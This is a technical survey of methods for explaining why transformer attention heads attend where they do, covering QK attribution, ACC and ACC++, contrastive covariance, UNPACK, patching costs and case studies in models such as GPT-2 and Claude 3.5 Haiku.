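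Freezing the attention weights removes the QK circuit from the graph. In the toy head, replacing the query (6, 0) with (0, 6) changes the metric by −3.970. With the attention weights frozen, the change is 0, because a query can affect the output only through those weights. The graph therefore has no edge from whatever produced the query. Each edge also sums the influence of all heads between two features, so it doesn't show which heads were involved.

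Other methods that Anthropic's researchers tried had the same gap. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe networks that learn which information heads move and which heads move it, but take the attention patterns from the original model. They regarded the formation of these patterns as the main unsolved problem. To address it, they trained one set of features for a head's queries and another for its keys, with each query feature interacting with only one key feature. When each feature was a single direction, they struggled to reproduce the attention patterns accurately with few active features. About a thousand features related to induction accounted for nearly all of the performance, however many others they added.

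### The terms of the score

QK attribution lets every query-side feature interact with every key-side feature. Kamath and colleagues took their features from sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. At position i,

x_i = Σ_f z_f(i) d_f + b + e_i

Here d_f is the direction of feature f and z_f(i) is how active it is at position i. The bias b is the same at every position, and e_i is the error, the part of the stream that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Substituting this into x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, and leaving out normalisation and the constant factor 1/√d_head, gives

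s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g z_f(i) z_g(j) d_fᵀ W_QK d_g
 + Σ_g z_g(j) bᵀ W_QK d_g + Σ_f z_f(i) d_fᵀ W_QK b + bᵀ W_QK b
 + e_iᵀ W_QK x_j + (x_i − e_i)ᵀ W_QK e_j

The first line contains the pairs of features. In the second line, bᵀ W_QK d_g is a preference for tokens with feature g that doesn't depend on the query's features. The other two terms in that line contain only the bias on the key side, so apart from differences in normalisation, they are the same for every source position and can't affect where the head attends. The third line contains every term that involves an error.

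A feature on the query or key side contributes nothing to the attention score without a suitable partner on the other side. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example from a decomposition of the weights. One part of a query matrix is highly active on forms of "to be", but it affects the output on only some of them, because its effect on attention depends on an earlier token activating a matching part of the key matrix.

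The terms always add up to the score, but this doesn't show that the features are the right ones. For a toy query (6, 0) and key (1, 0), using the two coordinates as features gives terms of 6 and 0. Using the diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 gives two terms of 3 each, and the total is still 6. The features need independent support, either from the texts on which they are active or from experiments that change them.

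Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that others had already computed QK attributions. Ge and colleagues did so in 2024 for heads already known to matter in the indirect-object task. In the same year, Wynrow and Sharkey trained autoencoders with a penalty that favored interactions between only a few pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find heads worth analyzing with QK attributions.

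### Large terms that explain nothing

Suppose a head has to choose between "Mary" and "John". One term adds 5 to the score of any name, and another adds 1 to the score of "Mary" because she is the indirect object:

| Token | Name term | Indirect-object term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.73 |
| John | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.27 |

The name term is the largest term in Mary's score, but it explains none of the preference for "Mary". Removing it from both scores leaves the weights at 0.73 and 0.27, whereas removing the indirect-object term makes them equal.

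The name term does matter if the text also contains "store", whose score is 0. The attention weights are then 0.730 for "Mary", 0.268 for "John" and 0.002 for "store". Without the name term, they would be 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. So the name term explains why the head attends to the names rather than to "store", and the indirect-object term explains why it attends more to "Mary" than to "John".

To explain why an attention head attends to one token more than another, the researcher should subtract the terms of one score from the matching terms of the other. QK attribution provides the terms for both scores because it works at every source position.

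### Which heads carry an edge

To find the heads worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which divide each edge of an attribution graph among the heads that carry it. For an edge from feature s at position p_s to feature t at position p_t, the loading of head h is

z_s z_t (d_tᵀ W_OV^h d_s) · a_h(p_t, p_s)

The product in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit converts the source feature into the target feature, and a_h is the attention weight. A head that attends strongly to the source but writes nothing relevant therefore has a loading near zero.

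This formula applies only when information passes through a single head between the two features. In the earlier graphs, features could be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 32 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or bypass them all, which gives 33 routes across one layer and 35,937 across three, not counting routes through other positions.

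Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so every route has to pass through features at each layer. Several heads in the same layer can still share an edge, but no edge contains a chain of heads.

They had also tried checkpoints on the outputs of attention layers, and transcoder-like replacements for those layers. Both let errors build up in the residual stream from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the graphs. The drawback of the method they chose is that influence through the feedforward layers is no longer linear, so an edge may describe only how the model responds to very small changes around one prompt.

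### Induction and antonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues first applied the method to the prompt about Aunt Sally. The heads with high loadings on the edge from the first "Sally" to the answer attended preferentially both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, the researchers steered (changed the strength of) the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed only the input to the QK circuits of the selected heads, so the values those heads copied stayed the same. When they removed the features, the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

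The aunt features at "Sally" came from the preceding word. In the heads that carried this information, "first name" features on the query side interacted with "title before a name" features on the key side. So these heads were previous-token heads that also attended more strongly to titles. The analysis left out the effect of position, which would matter if the text contained several people with titles.

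One head can use several matches at once. In an example with a longer name, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were small, so the head seems to make two separate comparisons and add the results. A bias term also favoured names in general.

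In another example, the model answered "grand" (big) when given a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small). The frozen graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but didn't explain why the model reversed the meaning. QK attribution found "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side of the heads that carried these edges. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" itself or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect. This supports the idea that the query gives these heads the information that an opposite is needed.

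### Multiple choice and checking a statement

The model had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, labelled A to C. The relevant heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of this preference came from the query's bias, which suggests that the heads favour correct answers in any context. Features indicating that the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer strengthened it.

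Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also added them to the tokens of A or C. They concluded from the changes in the model's answers that these features determine which option it selects. This test established what the key-side features represent more directly than the relabelling experiments in the Chinchilla study did, but it didn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph included features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms obscured the rest.

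For the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", the researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow". They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two groups of heads compared the tokens directly. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads did so when they conflicted. The contributions to the score were as follows:

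| Feature pair | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Positive | Negative |
| Red and banana | Negative | Positive |

The two groups of heads then wrote different information at the colour token, which led to "Yes" or "No". Because the inputs at "banana" were similar in both prompts, a graph that didn't separate the heads could not explain the difference.

In the steering test, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because the model outputs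 "Yes" only when several checks succeed.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Their queries at "23" contained a feature for numbers that are five apart, which matched "5" and conflicted with "6". The model seems to have checked a property of the sum without calculating it first. The heads' weights also fit this account, since the eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. These examples come from a few prompts in one model, and Kamath and colleagues call their account of the two groups preliminary.

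### What steering adds

A decomposition shows how much a feature contributes to the score, but the model's answer may not depend on that contribution. The feature may raise competing scores by the same amount, or other heads may supply the same answer. Steering inside the QK circuit tests whether the feature changes the attention pattern and whether that change affects the answer. It also excludes a direct effect through the values of the steered heads.

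In the induction example, the researchers had to steer roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, and they suspected backup behaviour in later heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. This fits their explanation, although freezing also blocks any other response in those heads. The heads that still had to be steered may each contribute part of the behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues found that restricting each feature to a single head made their models of attention considerably less accurate, which suggests that one behaviour is often spread over several heads.

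Steering can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. Suppose a single feature supplies the whole key (1, 0) at position A in the toy head:

| Strength of the feature | A's score | Weight on A | Weight on B | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 6 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 1.985 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| −1 (reversed) | −6 | 0.001 | 0.499 | −0.996 |

Removing the feature eliminates the preference for the right answer. Reversing it makes the model favour the wrong answer, B, although nothing in the run supports B. A feature in a typical sparse autoencoder never has a negative activation, so the last row doesn't show what happens when the feature is absent from a text.

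Patching from a donor prompt supplies a key that the model actually computes, but this key differs from the base key in every property that the prompts don't share. Steering changes one feature and leaves the others in place, even if they would normally change with it. A compromise is to set the feature to its value in a donor prompt and pass that change into the key alone. The size of the change is then realistic, though the combination of features may still be unusual.

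### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, take their directions from the head's own weights, so they need no autoencoder. Their method, ACC, builds on singular value decomposition of the QK matrix:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each u_k is a direction that the head reads on the query side, v_k is its partner on the key side, and σ_k is how strongly they interact. The score becomes a sum with one term per pair of directions, (x_iᵀ u_k) σ_k (v_kᵀ x_j), and no cross terms. Earlier, *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found that the signals between heads in GPT-2 Small often used only a few of these directions on the indirect-object task.

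ACC searches for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written to that subspace. Softmax makes this hard to calculate. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the poster for the 2025 paper, Franco and Crovella therefore replace the attention weight with relative attention, a linear quantity equal to the token's score minus the average score of all other tokens.

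Relative attention is positive whenever a token's weight is above 1/d, where d is the number of available tokens. The token's exponentiated score is then above the average exponentiated score of the other tokens, which is at least the exponential of their average score. But a token can have positive relative attention and a weight below 1/d. If three tokens have scores of 6, 7 and −20, the first has a relative attention of 12.5 but a weight of only 0.27, because the second receives most of the attention.

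Relative attention is linear, so it splits exactly into contributions from the singular directions. ACC selects the smallest set of directions whose contributions add up to the total, then does the same for the components that write to them. Because some contributions are negative, a few large positive ones can add up to the total. The procedure needs one run of the model.

Franco and Crovella found that the selected subspaces were consistently small. Removing the signals changed performance but barely changed the direction of the residual stream. The circuits they traced were comparable to those from other methods. They also found signals that direct attention to a default token when the head has nothing else to attend to.

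### From ACC to ACC++

In February 2026, Franco and colleagues replaced relative attention with the attention weight itself. Their new method, ACC++, explains one attention weight at a time:

1. Split the residual stream at the reading position into the outputs of earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each singular direction u_k. Every combination of component and direction is one candidate signal.
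3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signal, recalculate the softmax, and continue until the weight falls below a threshold τ.

The key-side procedure uses the directions v_k. It removes a signal from the keys at all source positions, because a signal at a competing token also affects the attention weight.

The example with "Mary", "John" and "store" shows why the change matters. Suppose the name term and the indirect-object term come from separate signals in the query, and the integrated gradients start with both signals absent. The methods then credit the two signals for the attention to "Mary" as follows:

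| Measure | Name signal | Indirect-object signal |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 5 | 1 |
| Relative attention | 2.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients of the weight | 0.165 | 0.232 |

Relative attention weights "John" and "store" equally as competitors to "Mary", so it still ranks the name signal first. Integrated gradients rank the indirect-object signal higher because "John" is the only strong competitor along most of the integration path. Their credits for the two signals add up to the increase in Mary's attention weight, from 0.333 to 0.730.

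ACC had also chosen directions and components separately, which could include combinations that contributed little. The changes made the circuits much smaller. These are the average sizes on the indirect-object task:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
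| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Most signals used a single singular direction. Franco and colleagues report a high overlap between their circuits and both published circuits and those found by patching methods. They also removed groups of signals on the indirect-object task. This often changed the model's performance, even though the altered residual stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original.

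A smaller circuit is easier to read, but the circuit's size depends on τ. Suppose three signals contribute 3, 2 and 1 to A's score of 6 in the toy head. Removing them in that order lowers A's weight from 0.995 to 0.909, then to 0.576, and finally to 0.333. With τ at 0.6, the method returns two signals, and at 0.5 it returns all three. Franco and colleagues set τ with a rule of thumb. Removing the returned signals ends the attention, but other signals may have supported it too. The tracing also stops at feedforward blocks because it doesn't identify what caused a block's signal.

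### One name mover with two sources of information

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to compare indirect-object sentences with the names in different orders. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the correct name came first or second, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups based on the wording.

Head 9.9, one of GPT-2's name movers, changed most notably. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct next word is "Kelly", the second name. Four earlier heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". One of the S-inhibition heads wrote a signal with the same description at the final "to", and the match led head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, head 9.9 relied on more general signals about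 parallel structure.

This account gives the keys a larger role than Wang and colleagues' original study did, though the descriptions of the signals are only suggestive. An experimenter could test it by changing only the four heads' contribution to the key at "Kelly", replacing it with what those heads write when "Kelly" is the first name. If the account is correct, head 9.9 should then attend less to "Kelly".

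### Contrastive covariance

ACC++ finds signals first and describes them later. Lee and colleagues start with a property that the researcher has already defined and look for the directions in which a query and a key match on it. They collect each query q with two keys, one that shares the property (k⁺) and one that doesn't (k⁻), and keep everything else the same on average. The contrastive covariance is

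ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

where E is the average over many examples. Any interaction that is equally strong with both keys cancels, including a general preference for names.

As a small example, suppose queries and keys each have two coordinates that are 1 or −1. The first coordinate represents the property of interest, and the second varies independently of the query. The average product of the first coordinates is 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others. All the other products average 0, so

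ΔC = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

Singular value decomposition then gives the direction (1, 0) in both query space and key space. In general, it gives a separate set of directions for each space. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions by counting how many singular values are needed for their squares to add up to 99 per cent of the total for all singular values.

Lee and colleagues validated the method on small attention heads trained to find one of 16 items by matching two hidden properties. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and each property had a known number of dimensions. The method recovered the number for each property as long as the two properties together had fewer dimensions than the head. For a causal test, the researchers exchanged a property's coordinates between the correct item's key and another item's key. Exchanging both properties moved all the attention to the other item,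 while exchanging random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

### Categories and bindings in trained models

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one experiment, they studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Using 2,000 prompts, they found that each of five categories needed only one direction. In 1,000 new prompts, exchanging the keys' coordinates in this five-dimensional subspace moved attention from the requested category to another one, but not all of it, so the heads must use other features too.

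Another experiment returned to entity binding, with prompts that list nine objects and their boxes and ask where one object is. Lee and colleagues looked for the positional signal, which they call order, and the lexical signal. To isolate order, the researchers kept the queried object the same and shuffled the list. To isolate the lexical signal, they compared the correct box with the box of an object named in an alternative question. They studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time:

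| Signal | Usual dimensions | Effect of exchanging its coordinates between two keys |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 2 or 3 | Moves some of the attention |
| Lexical | 9 or 10 | Moves some of the attention |
| Both | – | Moves most of the attention |
| Random subspaces of the same size | – | Almost none |

Unlike the swaps by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, these interventions change the keys but not the values. The results show that order and lexical information in the keys affects where these heads attend. Lee and colleagues measured attention, so their results don't establish whether the model's answer changes too.

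The subspaces can also divide a score into parts. Lee and colleagues first take the part of the query in the order subspace, then the part of the remainder in the lexical subspace, and leave the rest unexplained:

q = q_order + q_lexical + q_rest

Multiplying each part by a key gives its contribution to that key's score. In the example, the head relied more on the lexical signal, though this may be partly because that signal has more dimensions. The order part also added some to the score of one wrong box, and the lexical part added to the score of another. These errors would be hard to see in the attention weights. If the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which part the researcher removes first, because that part gets all the credit for the overlap.

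The unexplained part is the portion of a score that the chosen properties don't account for, like the error terms in QK attribution. If a third property also influenced the head's attention, its contribution would be part of this remainder but would not be identified.

### Following credit back to the input

All these methods explain the attention of particular heads. A researcher may instead want to know which words in the prompt led to an answer, through any number of heads. The information flow routes method traces such paths backwards, but it decomposes only the values, so it gives a word no credit for affecting the answer by directing attention. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, which traces credit through queries and keys as well as values, in a single run and without interventions.

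UNPACK divides a head's credit among the source positions and then among the earlier components that contributed to its inputs. It ranks components' influence on attention by how much each one's contribution varies across source positions. A component that adds 5 to every score therefore gets an influence of zero, which matches its lack of effect on the softmax output.

On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small, the best version gave the correct name more credit than any other token in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for the corresponding version that followed only the keys. The keys alone are therefore not enough, but no version followed only the values, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the queries and keys add to the values. The full version also divides credit equally among the three routes, regardless of their importance.

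UNPACK can start from a head instead of from the answer. When it traced the name movers' queries, an S-inhibition head was typically the highest-ranked earlier head. For the induction heads' keys, the highest-ranked previous-token head had a median rank of 3. Both results agree with the path patching by Wang and colleagues. However, the researchers had to specify whether to trace queries, keys or values. Without that restriction, early heads and feedforward blocks can score highly simply because many paths pass through them.

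## Choosing and combining the methods: cost, errors and checks

Exact patching, gradient estimates and score decompositions measure different quantities, so they can rank the same heads in different orders without any of them being wrong:

| | Exact patching | Gradient estimates | Score decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Change in the metric or the attention when a query, key or pattern takes its donor value | Approximation of that change | Part of an attention score that comes from each pair of features or components |
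| Needed beforehand | Prompt pairs | Prompt pairs and a metric with a nonzero gradient | A single prompt, plus trained features or another set of directions |
| Typical false positives | Effects of unnatural combinations of activations | Effects that start steeply and then level off | Large terms that raise all competing scores equally |
| Typical false negatives | Redundant heads or tokens, and anything the two prompts share | Saturated attention, and effects that cancel | Properties that no feature represents |
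| Claim it can support | On these prompts, this information changes where the head reads or what the model answers | These sites are worth patching first | These properties of the two tokens produced this score |

A decomposition needs no donor prompt, so researchers can apply it to ordinary text without writing a counterpart. Researchers use gradient estimates to save compute, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how many patches a study would otherwise need.

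### A budget for one study

For example, a model might have 32 layers of 32 heads and be tested on 100 pairs of 20-token prompts. Counting each head's query and key separately at each position gives 32 × 32 × 20 × 2 = 40,960 sites.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, and the softmax correction of Kramár and colleagues adds less than two forward passes. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, the estimates cost at most six per pair:

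| Procedure | Calculation | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every site exactly | 40,960 × 100 | 4,096,000 |
| Estimate every site, with the softmax correction | 6 × 100 | 600 |
| Patch the 50 highest-ranked sites exactly | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |
| Optional: add GradDrop to the estimates | 32 × 2 × 100 | 6,400 |

Estimating everything and then verifying 50 sites takes 5,600 units of compute, or 0.14 per cent of what exhaustive patching requires. Verification accounts for nearly nine tenths of that. Adding GradDrop, which corrects for effects that cancel, would more than double the total. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves the compute GradDrop needs, but GradDrop helps less on a set of 100 pairs than on a single pair.

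Exhaustive patching can be manageable on short prompts. At 100 runs a second, its four million runs would take about 11 hours, compared with one minute for the faster procedure. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 50 times as many sites, and each run takes at least 50 times as long. On the same hardware, exhaustive patching would then take more than three years and the faster procedure about 47 minutes. Patching finer components requires even more runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B.

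The experimenter can often shrink the search without gradients. Queries and keys before the first token that differs between the prompts are identical in both, so patching them does nothing. If the first difference is at token 15, only six positions remain and an exhaustive search falls to 1,228,800 runs. A hypothesis can narrow the search further. Finding the heads whose queries at the last token matter takes only 1,024 patches per pair, or 17 minutes for all 100 pairs at the same speed, so there is little point in estimating the effects instead.

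### How many sites to verify

A cutoff of fifty is arbitrary, and an underestimated site can easily fall below it. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that head 11 in layer 4 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who verified only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the 0.3 at which they flag an estimate as suspect, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

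They build on this with a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix, which estimates the effects of all components, flags those with a poor reliability score and corrects only these. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, it achieved 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting every head, using 28 per cent of the compute. In models with 8 billion or more parameters, the single-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. These figures are for whole heads. For queries and keys, the softmax correction takes less compute and should come first, and some of the remaining compute can be used to verify a longer list of sites. Verifying 500 sites instead of 50 would bring the total to 50,600, which is only 1.2 per cent of the total for exhaustive patching.

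Using the errors measured at the verified sites to correct the other estimates can make those estimates worse. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* tested this on feedforward neurons. Shifting the remaining estimates by the median error of the top-ranked components increased the average error in eight of nine settings, because components with large estimates have atypical errors. When the median came from a sample spread evenly over the ranks, the correction reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, with the same running time as verification alone.

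With 100 pairs, the budget is better used for more verification than for learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts. Where learning these errors helped to choose which attention heads to patch, it was projected to break even only after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. The learned corrections cut the error in estimates of heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion, but raised it by 52 per cent on the indirect-object task in one of the two models.

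Verifying the sites at the top of the list does not show whether sites further down have large effects. If an experimenter patches 300 randomly chosen sites from the rest and finds no large effect, then at 95 per cent confidence up to about 1 per cent of the remaining sites, or about 400, could still have one. Random sampling is therefore a weak test for rare misses. The bound that Kramár and colleagues derive from patching random subsets covers every remaining site, provided that effects roughly add. On a large set of prompts, obtaining this bound takes much less compute than verifying their top 1,024 sites on every pair.

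### The cost of prompts and features

Writing good prompt pairs can be a large part of the researchers' work. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how language models notice errors in simple addition. They wrote eight templates and filled them from lists of 12 instructions, more than 100 names and dozens of objects. They kept only words that were single tokens in each model and instructions of equal length, so that positions lined up within a template. To compare templates, they labelled the tokens by role, for instance "first digit of the result". They generated 6,000 prompt pairs per template for each of two types of error.

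Finding circuits with 5,000 of those pairs per template, for two error types and four models, takes 320,000 pairs. At four forward-pass equivalents per pair, the total is 1.28 million, so even a method that takes little compute per pair requires a lot on a large dataset. The whole study took about 350 hours on one A100 GPU, with models of at most 3.8 billion parameters.

QK attribution needs trained features, and training them can take more compute than all the patching experiments. Anthropic's researchers have used a dictionary of 10 million features for QK attribution. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries that approximate a model's feedforward blocks, for GPT-2. They considered this computationally prohibitive for a model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary sparse autoencoders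 are simpler, so we can't infer from this how much compute they need. If somebody has already published features for the model, researchers can use those instead of training their own. Otherwise, a decomposition into component outputs or the singular directions of W_QK needs no training, although its parts are harder to interpret.

### A combined study of arithmetic errors

*The Validation Gap* used gradient estimates, attention patterns and a patch in turn. Each prompt contains a worked solution to a word problem, and the model has to judge whether it is valid. In one type of error, the solution contains "5 + 8 = 16" but concludes that Jane has 13 apples. In the other, the sum is right but the solution concludes that she has 16. The circuit search uses the prompt with the error as the donor and the same prompt without the error as the base.

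Bertolazzi and colleagues scored all edges with attribution patching, separately at each token position. Starting from the 100 highest-ranked edges, they added 20 at a time until the circuit reproduced between 99 and 101 per cent of the model's logit difference. Each template needed between 100 and about 900 edges, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. They then kept the edges that appeared across templates. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 245 edges were enough for errors in the sum and 53 for errors in the conclusion, with 49 edges in both sets.

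The search for each circuit stopped when faithfulness reached 100 per cent, so the individual circuits' faithfulness is weaker evidence than it looks. The combined circuits' scores, which stayed close to 100 per cent across all eight templates, are more informative. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found this way may be incomplete. They used the plain gradient, which tends to miss queries and keys in saturated heads.

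Many of the edges led to heads in the middle layers, at the position of the conclusion. The researchers averaged the attention patterns of these heads over 5,000 prompts. Qwen splits numbers into digits, and all the numbers lay between 10 and 19, so they differed only in the second digit. Head 2 in layer 12 attended from a digit of the conclusion to the corresponding digit of the sum when the digits matched, and much less when they differed. The researchers called heads like this consistency heads. Other heads did the opposite. The two types are much like the concordance and discordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

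If the models rely on this comparison, they should overlook an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They did. A pair counts as correct here only if the model judges both of its prompts correctly:

| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the conclusion | Same error in both | Heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% | 6 |
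| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% | 6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% | 5 |

This is a good test because it could have failed. All four models can complete the sum correctly, so a model that used its own result would have detected the error.

In the causal test, the base prompt had the same error in both places and the donor prompt had it only in the sum. Patching the consistency heads made the models much better at detecting the error. As a control, the researchers patched the same number of randomly chosen heads.

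### Which activation the patch replaced

The main text describes the patch as replacing the heads' "latent activations", which could mean outputs, queries or several other things. The appendix specifies the attention matrix, multiplied by a constant:

A(base) ← α · A(donor)

The constant α was 3.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama, 3.3 for Qwen-2.5-Math and 3.4 for Phi-3.

Replacing the attention pattern keeps the base run's values, so the experiment separates which tokens the heads attend to from what they copy, but multiplying A by 3.1 complicates this. If A contains the weights after softmax, as the name suggests, each row sums to 3.1 instead of 1. In the toy head, multiplying the clean run's weights by 3.1 raises the metric from 1.985 to 6.15, although the head still attends to the same token. If A contains the scores before softmax, the factor widens the gaps between them, so a gap of 1 would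 make one weight 22 times another instead of 2.7 times.

Some of the effect could therefore come from amplifying these heads. Random heads don't control for this, because amplifying a head that matters to the task may change the answer even if amplifying a random head does not. Controlling for it would require scaling the consistency heads' own base patterns by the same factor and subtracting the resulting effect from the patch's effect, or repeating the patch with α = 1.

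The patch also does not separate queries from keys, but the prompts almost do. If base and donor have the same numbers apart from the conclusion, they are identical up to the conclusion's second digit, and so are the keys at the sum. At that digit, attention to the sum can differ between the runs only because of the query and the competing key at the digit's own position. Replacing the query there, in the six heads and without scaling, would test whether the query carries the digit to be matched. Even patching the query of every head in Qwen-2.5-1.5B at that position takes only 336 runs per pair.

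The study supports the claim that changing and amplifying these heads' attention changes the model's verdict. The evidence that their QK circuits compare digits is the averaged patterns and the models' failure on repeated errors. Together these make a strong case, but neither involves intervening on a query or a key.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked why the models don't use their own arithmetic. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the residual stream, could read the correct sum mostly in higher layers, after the consistency heads had acted. Adding the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the sum to the stream in layer 1 at the second digit greatly improved Qwen-2.5-1.5B's detection of repeated errors. That intervention changes queries, keys and values in nearly every layer, so it shows that the missing information helps but not how the model uses it.

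### The same head on different data

The consistency heads were named for what they do on eight templates of arithmetic problems, and they may do something different or broader on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) developed an interactive tool for viewing a head's attention over a wide range of text and used it to revisit heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier studies had examined on narrow tasks.

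One of these heads helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also links the pieces of long words and of years. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours formed separate clusters. Patching this head on a line-width task would correctly identify its role in that task, but naming the head after that role would be misleading because it has two others.

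The years also show the limits of explaining examples one at a time. QK attributions matched a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which would suggest that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a cutoff that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

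A second head had seemed to select the answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained one. It appears to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, including the next speaker in a dialogue. The features that produce the match differ between contexts, but the head's key weights map several of them to similar directions. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, though they checked only a handful of examples and could not describe it precisely enough to test it on the rest.

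A third head was tested narrowly, on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". QK attribution traced this partly to a Zambia feature that an earlier head had written at "a".

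Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, but replacing it with other African countries also lowered it, to a median of 0.27. Most of the drop therefore came from removing "Ivory Coast", and comparing 0.27 with 0.08 gives a fairer estimate of the effect of a matching country. Without the other countries as a control, the effect would have seemed about four times as large.

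Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed behaviour that depends on competition between keys. For example, a head might attend to a name if there is one and to a line break otherwise.

### Making attention sparse before the search

Another way to cut the cost is to change the model. Draye and colleagues continued the training of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on the number of attention links. Each link between a reading position i and a source position j gets a gate g_ij:

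output_i = Σ_j g_ij a_ij W_O v_j

The gate is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise, where σ is the logistic function. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a set target. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. After training, 0.22 per cent of the links remained in GPT-2 and 0.44 per cent in OLMo-7B.

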